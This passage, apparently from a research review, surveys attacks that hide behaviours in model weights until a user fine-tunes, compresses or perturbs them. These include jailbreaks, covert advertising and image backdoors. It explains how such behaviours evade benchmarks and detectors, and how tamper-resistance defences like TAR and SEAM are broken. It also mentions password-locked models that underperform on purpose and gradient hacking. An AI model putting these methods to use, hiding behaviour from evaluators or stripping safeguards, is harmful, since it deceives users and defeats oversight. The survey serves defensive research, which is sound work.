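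For every dataset that Gloaguen and colleagues used to simulate fine-tuning, the attack did worst on a user who trained on that same dataset, although one might expect a match to help the attacker. For instance, a user's run on medical questions gave only 2.1% when the simulation also used medical questions, compared with 40.1% when it used general instructions. They don't establish why. The result means that FAB's designer needs to know less about the user's data than the designer of the gate, who had to predict which way the data would push one particular weight.

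### Can the user detect it?

Benchmark scores can partly reveal that a model has been prepared this way. The prepared 3B jailbreak model scored 56.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68.5% for the original, and 42.7% on a programming test, compared with 56.7%. On five other tests it lost no more than 3.5 points. Someone who compared it with the official model would notice the losses, but an attacker can avoid the comparison by offering a model with a new ability. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a 3B model to be good at Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and then prepared it with FAB. It scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for the base model, and fine-tuning it on medical questions raised its rate of advertising from 1.4% to 92.3%.

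The most direct check is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. A public safety report on the original download doesn't cover the weights that the user ends up with. Because the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps, a user can also test during the run and stop early if the tests find it.

Repeating the tests works only if they would reveal the behaviour. A general safety test would catch a jailbroken model but may not catch advertising for one company. It would almost certainly miss the version that advertises only when the prompt contains a particular word, unless the tester happened to use that word.

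Adding random noise to the weights is a check that takes less compute than training them. Gloaguen and colleagues did this to the prepared Llama 3.2 1B and counted the advertisements it produced. They measured the size of the noise as its Euclidean length in each layer.

| Noise added to each layer | Full FAB | FAB trained without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 94.5% |
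| 3 | 97.7% | 95.6% |

Moving the weights once in a random direction, by a distance of 2, switched the behaviour on more completely than any of the fine-tuning runs on this model. Evidently the user's data doesn't need any particular content, as long as the weights move far enough. A training run may also work against the behaviour by teaching ordinary answers. The number of steps in a run is therefore a poor guide to how close a prepared model is to misbehaving.

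The tester has to choose the right amount of noise. At 0.5, the test would have missed the hidden behaviour, and much larger noise would damage any model's answers. To test for a hidden jailbreak, the tester would also need to add the same noise to an untampered model for comparison, since noise might weaken that model's safeguards too.

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can reveal a hidden behaviour because rounding moves the weights much as noise does. In the same model, 4-bit quantization raised advertising from 0.3% to 91.8%, but 8-bit quantization, which moves the weights much less, gave only 0.4%. A user can run this check with standard software in far less time than fine-tuning takes.

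Gloaguen and colleagues tried both probes only on models whose maker had not tried to pass them. An attacker who knew about the probes could add a fourth term to the loss that rewards good behaviour under noise or rounding. It is an open question whether the model could still misbehave after fine-tuning, but a clean result from either probe can't rule out a hidden behaviour.

### Larger models

All the models in the FAB experiments had 3 billion weights or fewer, which is small by current standards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list this among FAB's main limitations, along with its heavy computation and the drop in success when the user's task conflicts with the behaviour. They consider it unclear how far the attack generalises. The computation is less of an obstacle for small models, since preparing the 1B model with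 50 simulated steps took about three and a half hours. But the simulated fine-tuning multiplies the computation in every round for larger models too.

A related attack provides some evidence from larger models. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) took four models of up to 8 billion weights and hid behaviours that appear when a user compresses a model or merges it with another. The behaviour appeared in more than 20% of responses in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behaviour and modification. They had not designed the attack for fine-tuning, but in a preliminary experiment even harmless fine-tuning could activate the behaviour instead of removing it.

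The attack also worked under several kinds of compression that its makers had not simulated, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model had become sensitive to changes in its weights generally. That fits the FAB results with noise, where the weights did not have to move in any particular direction. It also suggests that the FAB experiments stopped at 3 billion weights more because of limited resources than because larger models resist the attack, though nobody has yet shown the full fine-tuning attack in a large model.

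In their measurements, the effect of quantization also varied by method, so a tester who tries only one could miss a planted behaviour. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a planted advertising behaviour, one 4-bit method raised the rate from 1% to 97%, while another raised it only to 17%. In the jailbreak version, a third method raised the rate from 6% to 11%, which a tester might dismiss as chance. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing a model in the exact form in which it will run.

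### Learning a backdoor and then suppressing it

Work on image networks has achieved the same result without simulating the user's training. The attacker teaches the network a backdoor, suppresses it, and relies on the user's fine-tuning to undo the suppression. As with other backdoors, the attacker has to place a trigger in an image to exploit it, but the trigger works only after fine-tuning has undone the suppression.

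Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, noted that a network often partly recovers a backdoor when someone trains it away and then fine-tunes the network on clean images. They tried to make the recovery more complete. They first trained a network to assign any image with the trigger to a class of their choice. Then they trained it to classify those images correctly, changing only some of its layers.

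The other layers still respond to the trigger, and the changed layers compensate for that response. Shin and Park describe this balance as unstable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, and nothing in the training preserves the balance because clean images never contain the trigger.

They tested three networks on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of trigger, a small patch of pixels and a nearly invisible pattern that differed from image to image. The table gives the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

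| Network and trigger | After planting | After suppression | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, patch | 97.09% | 0.07% | 94.07% |
| ResNet18, invisible | 99.98% | 0.27% | 84.65% |
| VGG16, patch | 96.65% | 0.04% | 93.23% |
| VGG16, invisible | 99.69% | 0.60% | 48.54% |
| EfficientNet-B0, patch | 97.35% | 0.49% | 86.13% |
| EfficientNet-B0, invisible | 99.80% | 0.38% | 58.17% |

The networks classified ordinary images about equally well at every stage, including while the backdoor was dormant. ResNet18 with the patch trigger, for example, stayed at about 95% accuracy throughout.

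How reliably fine-tuning activated the backdoor depended on how many layers were trained and which images were used. Fine-tuning more layers sometimes pushed the trigger's success rate below 10%, probably because it also changed the layers that held the backdoor. When Shin and Park fine-tuned VGG16 on images with JPEG compression damage, the invisible trigger worked at least about 98% of the time, roughly twice as often as in the original test. For EfficientNet-B0 with the patch trigger, the same damage reduced the success rate to between 42% and 60%.

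In FAB's snapshots, too, the behaviour appears openly and then disappears from the released model. Both methods leave the behaviour in the weights and add something fragile that hides it. FAB explicitly trains for what happens once the hiding fails, whereas Shin and Park rely on a tendency that networks already have.

### Surviving a move to a new task

In Shin and Park's study, the user kept training the network on the same ten classes of image. Many users instead take a network trained on general photographs and fine-tune all of it for a quite different task, such as sorting aerial views. This is harder for the attacker because the training changes the weights more and is likely to erase a backdoor.

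Two earlier methods avoided the difficulty. Latent backdoors, from 2019, are placed in the early layers and depend on the user keeping those layers frozen. Hibernated backdoors, from 2022, align the gradient of the user's task loss with that of the backdoor loss. To first order, a step that lowers the task loss then also lowers the backdoor loss, even though the user's data contain no triggers. But the alignment holds only near the weights and data for which the attacker arranged it.

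Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, aimed for a backdoor that survives full fine-tuning on a new task. The attacker needs a modest collection of images for the task the user is likely to have in mind, though not the user's own images. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a clean network on these images, and search for a faint pattern that pushes all the copies towards the attacker's class but doesn't do so in the original network.
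2. Train the original network on the new task and on the backdoor at the same time.
3. Train it to stop responding to the pattern, while staying close to the original network.

In the main test, the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes. The attacker's class was "parking lot". The trigger worked on 99.51% of images after the second stage, 0.01% after the third and 87.05% after the user's fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network classified 92.87% of clean photographs correctly.

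Jin and colleagues compared several methods before and after the user's fine-tuning. CLIP is an image model originally trained on images with captions, and SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

| Method | ResNet-18, SVHN | ResNet-50, RESISC | CLIP, RESISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 7.24% → 54.10% | 0.01% → 87.05% | 6.11% → 60.41% |
| Hibernated | 11.65% → 53.81% | 6.96% → 12.30% | 2.12% → 2.10% |
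| FAB, adapted to images | 99.94% → 52.33% | 97.25% → 22.40% | 99.96% → 2.01% |
| Latent | not given | 1.27% → 2.26% | 0.74% → 1.88% |

The hibernated backdoor did just as well as Poison-then-Hide on house numbers, but Poison-then-Hide did better on aerial photographs. The adapted version of FAB failed in the opposite way to the others, with a backdoor that was obvious before fine-tuning and mostly faded afterwards. This is weak evidence about FAB in language models, because the adaptation had to combine it with a fixed trigger and a different kind of network.

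The low rates before fine-tuning on RESISC also call for some caution. The hidden ResNet-50 classified only 2.09% of clean aerial photographs correctly, no better than guessing among 45 classes. A network that can't yet classify these photographs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that depends on the new task. Shin and Park demonstrated concealment more convincingly, because their networks already performed well on the images they were tested on.

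Jin and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to the second stage, in which the network learns the user's kind of task along with the backdoor. Among networks saved at different points in that stage, those with higher accuracy on clean images tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). A network that already has good features for the task may need to change less during fine-tuning, which would leave more of the backdoor intact. But good features aren't enough, since the hibernated network had 68% accuracy before fine-tuning and still reached only 12.30%. The trigger mattered too, as fine-tuning largely erased backdoors with simpler patterns.

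Unlike in FAB, the attacker must guess the user's task fairly well. A backdoor that Jin and colleagues prepared with the RESISC aerial photographs still worked on 94.11% of images when the user trained a ResNet-50 on a different collection of aerial photographs. But one prepared with house numbers failed when the user trained on handwritten digits. By a stricter measure, which counts only images that the trigger moves into the attacker's class, the rate was 45.22% on house numbers and 0.04% on handwritten digits. The user's network classified the digits with 99.39% accuracy, so the failure wasn't due to poor training.

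The user's data can also erase the backdoor by accident. When it included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, the trigger stopped working. With copies of a quarter of those images, the trigger worked about 47% of the time on average, but this varied enormously between runs. LoRA hindered this attack less than it hindered FAB. In a single LoRA run that trained only 2.54% of the combined parameters of the network and adapter, the trigger worked on 54.98% of images, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

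### Why standard backdoor detectors miss it

Many detectors search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small change that reliably makes the network assign images to one class, and reports a backdoor if one class is unusually easy to reach. Before fine-tuning, a dormant backdoor's trigger doesn't have this effect, so the search finds nothing, and even a defender who knew the exact trigger would see normal outputs. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave Shin and Park's network with a dormant backdoor an anomaly score of 0.672, compared with 0.778 for a clean network and 4.02 for a network with an ordinary backdoor.

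A user who tests a network after fine-tuning may still miss a fully active image backdoor if they don't know the trigger. The detector Neural Cleanse flagged only one of Jin and colleagues' five fine-tuned networks, and it suspected the wrong classes. A second detector, DECREE, flagged none. By contrast, FAB's jailbreak shows up in an ordinary safety test.

Attempts to remove the backdoor without identifying it had mixed results. Pruning deletes parts of a network that are barely active on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, Shin and Park's backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after pruning and fine-tuning, but heavy pruning almost eliminated it on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of images.

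Jin and colleagues found that further training could reverse an apparent repair. Pruning a fine-tuned network reduced the trigger's success rate to 20.13%, but also cut accuracy to 61.69%. A user would naturally fine-tune again to recover the lost accuracy. Doing so restored accuracy to 92.38%, but also raised the trigger's success rate to 47.63%. Another repair method, MIMIC, lowered the success rate below 4%, but further clean training raised it again, to as much as 47.49%. The defender therefore needs to test for the backdoor again after any training that follows a repair.

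One specialised defence, CLIP-Inspector, did work. It searches for triggers using images from outside the user's task, and it flagged all five prepared CLIP models. Its repair reduced the trigger's success rate to 2.15% and kept accuracy at 95.07%. But it applies only to CLIP, and nobody has a comparable tool for the ResNet networks in these tests. A general defence would be easier to design if researchers knew how clean training revives the backdoor. Jin and colleagues prove bounds on how far fine-tuning can move the weights and on when a simulated run predicts a real one, but they say these results don't explain the revival.

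## Can weights be prepared so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model?

The two loops that plant a behaviour in a model can also help a model resist harmful fine-tuning. An attacker using FAB simulates a user's fine-tuning and rewards the model for misbehaving afterwards. A developer can instead simulate a malicious user's fine-tuning and reward the model for staying safe. If this works, the model keeps its safeguards even when someone fine-tunes it to remove them, a property called tamper resistance.

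The model must still be able to learn other tasks, or it loses much of its value as an open-weight model. A small early experiment shows how easily preparation can make a model resist harmful fine-tuning without preserving this ability.

### A network that could not learn a sine wave

Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, looked for starting weights that would make a four-layer network output 1 for every input, even after it was trained to output the sine of the input. (Gradient hacking is the idea that a network might influence its own training.) In each round, Pope trained a copy of the network on the sine wave for 70 to 120 SGD steps, measured how far its output then was from 1, and computed the gradient of that error back through all the steps to the starting weights.

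An ordinary network's output began to bend towards the sine wave within 10 steps. After 100,000 rounds of meta-training, the prepared network's output stayed flat throughout. Training could still change the constant that the last layer adds, and the starting weights compensated for this by starting the output at about 1.68, which 70 steps of training on the sine wave lowered to about 1.

When a commenter asked whether longer training would succeed, Pope tried 10,000 steps with 10,000 times the learning rate, a different optimiser, and a penalty that shrank the weights. The network still did not learn the sine wave.

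Another commenter, gwern, asked whether the network could learn any other function or was frozen. It was almost completely frozen. Pope found that the ReLUs feeding the last layer received only negative numbers, so they output zero for every input and the network could learn only a different constant. A third commenter, leogao, had suspected this and pointed out that a ReLU stuck at zero can protect only the parts of a network that training isn't using. The gate in the earlier toy network hid its stored behaviour in the same way. Pope began the reverse experiment, training a network to output a sine wave and resist retraining to a constant, but posted no results in the discussion.

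### Simulating the attacker

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make the resistance selective in a working language model. Their method, TAR ("tampering attack resistance"), is mainly meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test related expert knowledge instead of the dangerous details.

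TAR first gives Llama 3 8B an ordinary safeguard by training its internal activations on the forbidden subject towards random values. Then it runs 750 rounds of meta-training:

1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the way, measure the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the copy's predictions about the forbidden subject are close to random guesses.
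3. Measure how well the original weights predict ordinary text, and how far their activations on it have drifted.
4. Take one step on the original weights to lower a weighted sum of these losses, then discard the copy. This is the outer loop.

Like FAB, TAR uses the first-order approximation. Unlike MAML's outer loop, which helps the inner loop succeed, TAR's searches for starting weights from which the attacker's training in the inner loop fails.

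Training the model to raise the attacker's loss worked badly. The loss shot up during the first few simulated steps and then fell again, so an attacker who trained for slightly longer would have succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

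### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two models in 24. The attacks used 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The table gives accuracy on the forbidden questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the related subjects removed.

| Subject | Forbidden questions, unprotected | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, unprotected → TAR |
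|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On biosecurity, the best earlier method tested let accuracy return to 61.3%. TAR's initial safeguard did no better without meta-training against simulated attacks, at 61.6%, so the meta-training accounts for nearly all of TAR's resistance. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

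Unlike Pope's network, the model protected with TAR could still learn a harmless subject. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the forbidden questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

A second version of TAR, meant to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, was much weaker. After five kinds of attack, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3.

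Training with TAR against simulated 64-step attacks gave consistent protection for 500 steps. In tests with simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations protected the model for longer. FAB also needed simulations of more than a few steps. But TAR's protection depended on which attacks it had simulated. One kind of attack brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the inner loop, full-length attacks of that kind reached only 29.7%.

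When an attack on TAR failed, it usually damaged the model's general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as a problem for the attacker, but they warn that an innocent user whose data happens to include the forbidden subject could also end up with a poor model.

### Making the damage deliberate

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method designed so that training a model on harmful examples ruins its other abilities. The prepared model remains useful as released.

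It does this without simulating an attack. SEAM computes one gradient on harmful examples and another on ordinary ones, then trains the weights so that the two point in opposite directions. By the first-order estimate, a plain SGD step on harmful data has this effect:

change in ordinary loss ≈ − learning rate × (ordinary gradient · harmful gradient)

If the gradients are opposed, their dot product is negative and a step of harmful fine-tuning raises the ordinary loss. Suppose the harmful gradient has length 2, the ordinary gradient has length 0.5, their cosine similarity is −0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01. One step raises the ordinary loss by 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, a negligible amount. If the gradients stayed the same for 250 steps, the rise would be 2, enough to cut the typical probability of each correct next word to about a seventh of its original value. SEAM opposes the gradients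 in this way so that harmful fine-tuning destroys useful behaviours. Hibernated backdoors instead align two gradients to activate a hidden behaviour.

The full loss has three terms:

total loss = unlearning loss + refusal loss + 0.01 × cosine similarity of the two gradients

The unlearning loss makes harmful answers less likely before an attack begins, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning to produce them, which damages the model more. The refusal loss trains the model to decline harmful requests. Changing the angle between two gradients requires second derivatives, whose effect Wang and colleagues estimate by shifting the weights slightly and recomputing each gradient.

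They prepared Llama 2 7B in 500 steps and attacked it with 250 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. In one test, the examples came from categories of harm that the preparation had not covered. The table gives a harmfulness score, based on a classifier's rating of the responses, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Attacker's learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
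|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Lowest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2.5 times the lowest | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 4 times | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 times | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 10 times | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The same 250 steps lowered the prepared model's ability by 24 points and the unprotected model's by less than 3. Without the cosine term, the attacks left ability largely intact, so the opposed gradients caused the collapse. The designer's preparation of the starting weights therefore determined whether a short training run would ruin the model's abilities or be harmless to them, though the run still took hundreds of steps.

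The model prepared with SEAM learned four ordinary tasks about as well as the original. It scored 94.4% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 18.8%. This fits the formula, since opposed gradients also mean that a training step on ordinary data should make harmful answers less likely.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions, but their table shows that the attack with the lowest learning rate did, by a small margin. SEAM also makes the gradients oppose each other only at the weights the developer releases, and nothing keeps them opposed as training changes the weights.

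### Replacing the simulated training

TAR's simulations take a lot of compute because every round contains a fine-tuning run. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces that run with a second neural network, which takes the model's internal activations as input and directly outputs a harmful LoRA addition. It trains the two networks in turn, the second to produce more damaging additions and the model to prefer safe answers even with the addition in place. A separate loss, computed without the addition, preserves the model's general abilities.

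Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights against 52 attacks, many of which did not change the weights. They report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences and lost less than 0.5% on general benchmarks. If those figures are right, tamper resistance does not have to reduce general knowledge as much as TAR does. However, the learned attacker is only a substitute for real fine-tuning, and the later durability studies described below did not test AntiDote.

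### How the protection wore off

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of TAR's own test attacks, each with 1,000 fine-tuning steps, on the published biosecurity model. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, varying the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, not far below the original model's score.

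Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software library that overrode their random seeds, which made their tests reuse data orders from TAR's training. Their revised results show steady resistance for 500 steps and variable resistance by 1,000. They had originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

Fine-tuning on text chosen to exclude the forbidden subject also largely restored the answers, so most of the knowledge must have remained latent in the weights. Qi and colleagues found the same with RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to make its activations on harmful text more like random noise. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. They caution against calling such methods "unlearning".

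Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR fail. In those runs, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that these steps changed the weights too much and damaged the model. Since the runs used AdamW, which limits how far each weight moves per step, the model's sensitivity to weight changes may matter more than the size of the steps. Either way, the protection seems to depend on instability in the first few steps, because when training stayed stable through them, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back consistently.

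In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker may not need to fine-tune. They used TAR and SEAM to protect the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked it with two known methods that involve no gradient steps. The table gives the share of one benchmark's harmful requests that the model answered, and its general knowledge score before any attack.

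| Model | Before the attack | After the strongest attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 13% | 86% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 28% | 47.4% |

These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack succeeded. With a single variant chosen in advance, one of the methods still got answers to 58% of requests from the SEAM model, but only 6% from the TAR model. TAR therefore gave real protection here, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 20 points. Kuo and colleagues argue that both defences suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pretraining data to keep that knowledge out of the weights from the start.

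### Training for longer than the defender did

An attacker can also keep fine-tuning for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR, SEAM and AntiDote, and concluded that each protects against an attacker with assumed limits, such as a maximum change to the weights or the length of a simulated attack. They then tested six other defences on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with three learning rates, for 3,375 steps.

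In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was 0.022. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

One defence, VAA, was nearly an exception. When it was applied to Zephyr, the model's harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069, but its general ability at release was also much lower, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. On another model, harmfulness reached only 0.241 by the end of the attack, while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which would leave an attacker with a poor tool. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, and they can't say whether the defence that held would survive more training.

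A natural response is to simulate longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explains why this should help and why it may not be enough. The defender wants the gradient of the model's safety after the attacker's *T* steps, but approximates it from a simulation of *S* steps. When *S* is no greater than *T* and the learning rate is small, the relative error of that gradient is at most about

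learning rate × (*A* × *T* + *B* × (*T* − *S*))

Here *A* depends on the curvature of the attacker's loss, and *B* depends on the curvature of the safety loss and the relative size of the two gradients. Simulating the full attack removes the second term. The first term remains because it comes from the first-order approximation, and it grows with every step the attacker takes.

The method in that work, PATCHER, reduces the computation needed for long simulated attacks by reusing them. It runs a many-step attack and records the total change in the weights. Over the next several updates, it trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change added. PATCHER was tested on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using nine combinations of attack data and test. After full fine-tuning, the PATCHER-trained model answered between 15.7% and 71.4% of harmful requests, depending on the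 combination. The range was 25.2–76.1% with ordinary safety training, and TAR did worse than either, at 72.1–97.0%. PATCHER was safer than ordinary safety training in every combination, but by less than five percentage points in the worst one.

### Some runs or all of them

These results look much worse for defences than FAB's uneven results do for attackers, although both kinds of preparation often failed when someone trained the model in an unexpected way. This is because a defence has to work in more fine-tuning runs than an attack does.

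Suppose a planted behaviour appears in 20% of fine-tuning runs and a safeguard fails in 20%. If 10,000 people each fine-tune the model with the planted behaviour, about 2,000 end up with a model that misbehaves, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones. Someone trying to remove the safeguard can start again from the original weights after every failure, so the safeguard has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of surviving ten independent attempts. One success gives that person a model they can copy without limit.

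An average over many runs is therefore a fair measure of a planted behaviour, but it is misleading for a defence, because the best result matters much more to a determined attacker. TAR averaged 35.2% on biosecurity questions after 26 attacks, but Qi and colleagues pushed the best result above 60% by repeating the same attacks. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update.

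Someone who plants a behaviour can add whatever they want to the weights and only needs to hide it. A defender usually starts with a model that already contains the harmful knowledge, and must prevent any fine-tuning an attacker might try from recovering it, while still allowing the fine-tuning that ordinary users need.

Repeated attempts still take time and money, and a safeguard that takes 1,000 steps to remove may deter some people whom a ten-step one would not. The asymmetry also disappears when a user fine-tunes a model once on data that happen to include some harmful examples, because that user isn't trying to find a run that breaks the safeguard. Wang and colleagues tested a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on it raised the unprotected model's harmfulness from 5.0% to 76.6%, while the SEAM model reached only 9.5% and kept its general abilities.

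## How much can a little training release in models that nobody prepared?

The harmful knowledge that makes tamper resistance difficult comes from ordinary pretraining, and nobody planned how later training might bring it out. If small updates can have large effects mainly because of what the weights already contain, ordinary models should also sometimes change sharply after a little training.

A few training steps can sometimes sharply change the behaviour of a model that nobody prepared. In Gao and Gao's rounding test, one step raised an ordinary model's score on logic puzzles from 17% to 84%. The step may have released an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model something new that was simple enough to learn quickly. We can't tell which happened from the scores before and after the step. It helps more to compare models that perform equally badly but have learned different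 things, or to fine-tune a model on data that doesn't contain the ability that appears.

### Refusals and passwords

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a little fine-tuning can undo this. The usual early reference is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi and others, 2023), which Kuo and colleagues cite for the finding that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals.

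In the SEAM experiments, 250 steps on harmful examples raised the harmfulness score of an unprepared Llama 2 7B from 5.0% to 78.5%. In the FAB experiments, 2,000 steps on harmless programming data raised the jailbreak rate of an unprepared Llama 3.2 3B from 4.4% to 42.7%. In their 2026 tests, Li and colleagues also found that training on harmless examples alone can compromise a chat model's safety training, although the effects of fine-tuning attacks varied greatly between models.

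The programming data did not contain answers to harmful requests, so the model must have learned those answers earlier, and fine-tuning only had to weaken its tendency to refuse.

Greenblatt and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2024 using "password-locked" models. They trained each model to show an ability when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a weaker model otherwise. The model's performance with the password shows that the ability is in the weights, even though a test without it would miss the ability. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations brought the ability back without the password. *Deep Ignorance* cites this study and several later ones, up to 2025, as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples is an efficient way to bring out hidden abilities.

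### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. One widely used method, RMU ("representation misdirection for unlearning"), pushes the model's activations on that subject towards a random vector and is meant to leave its other activations unchanged. Developers can instead filter the subject out of the pretraining data, which also produces a model that does badly on it. If unlearning only hides knowledge, the unlearned model should recover it faster than a filtered model can learn it.

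In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They trained one model on all the articles, then applied RMU to suppress its knowledge of biology. They trained a second without the articles classified as biology, and a third without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned all three on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology articles as well as an untreated model.

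| Model's history | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read biology, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Never read biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Never read biology or related articles | 350 | 92 million |

The models all had the same fine-tuning, so the sevenfold difference came from their starting weights. About 137 million of the dataset's 3.7 billion tokens (3.7%) were biology. The filtered models needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as filtering had removed, while the unlearned model needed about a tenth as much.

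*Deep Ignorance* pretrained larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Its stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8–9% of documents. It tested the models on the WMDP biosecurity questions, excluding those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered model scored 34.7% and the unfiltered one 43.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The filter had no apparent effect on unrelated abilities.

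*Deep Ignorance* then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. In the ten earlier studies of such attacks that the paper lists, the attacks ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forbidden subject. They had protected some unfiltered models with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on forbidden text point in an unrelated direction. They fine-tuned these models and the filtered ones on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biosecurity knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

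This is hard to explain as new learning. If the circuit-broken models had learned the answers from WikiText, the filtered models should have learned them too. The answers must already have been in the circuit-broken weights, and fine-tuning on almost anything was enough to uncover them.

Filtering has limits even for knowledge. The filtered models could answer questions about the forbidden subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the *Deep Ignorance* researchers accept that an attacker could run it for longer. They think good data may be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000 to make. This fits the limit on added information, because an attacker must already have the missing knowledge to train it into a model.

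### When filtering removes less than it seems to

Newer results make filtering look much weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the documents that were most medical, up to 20% of all the text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

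| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed more than 800 times as many.

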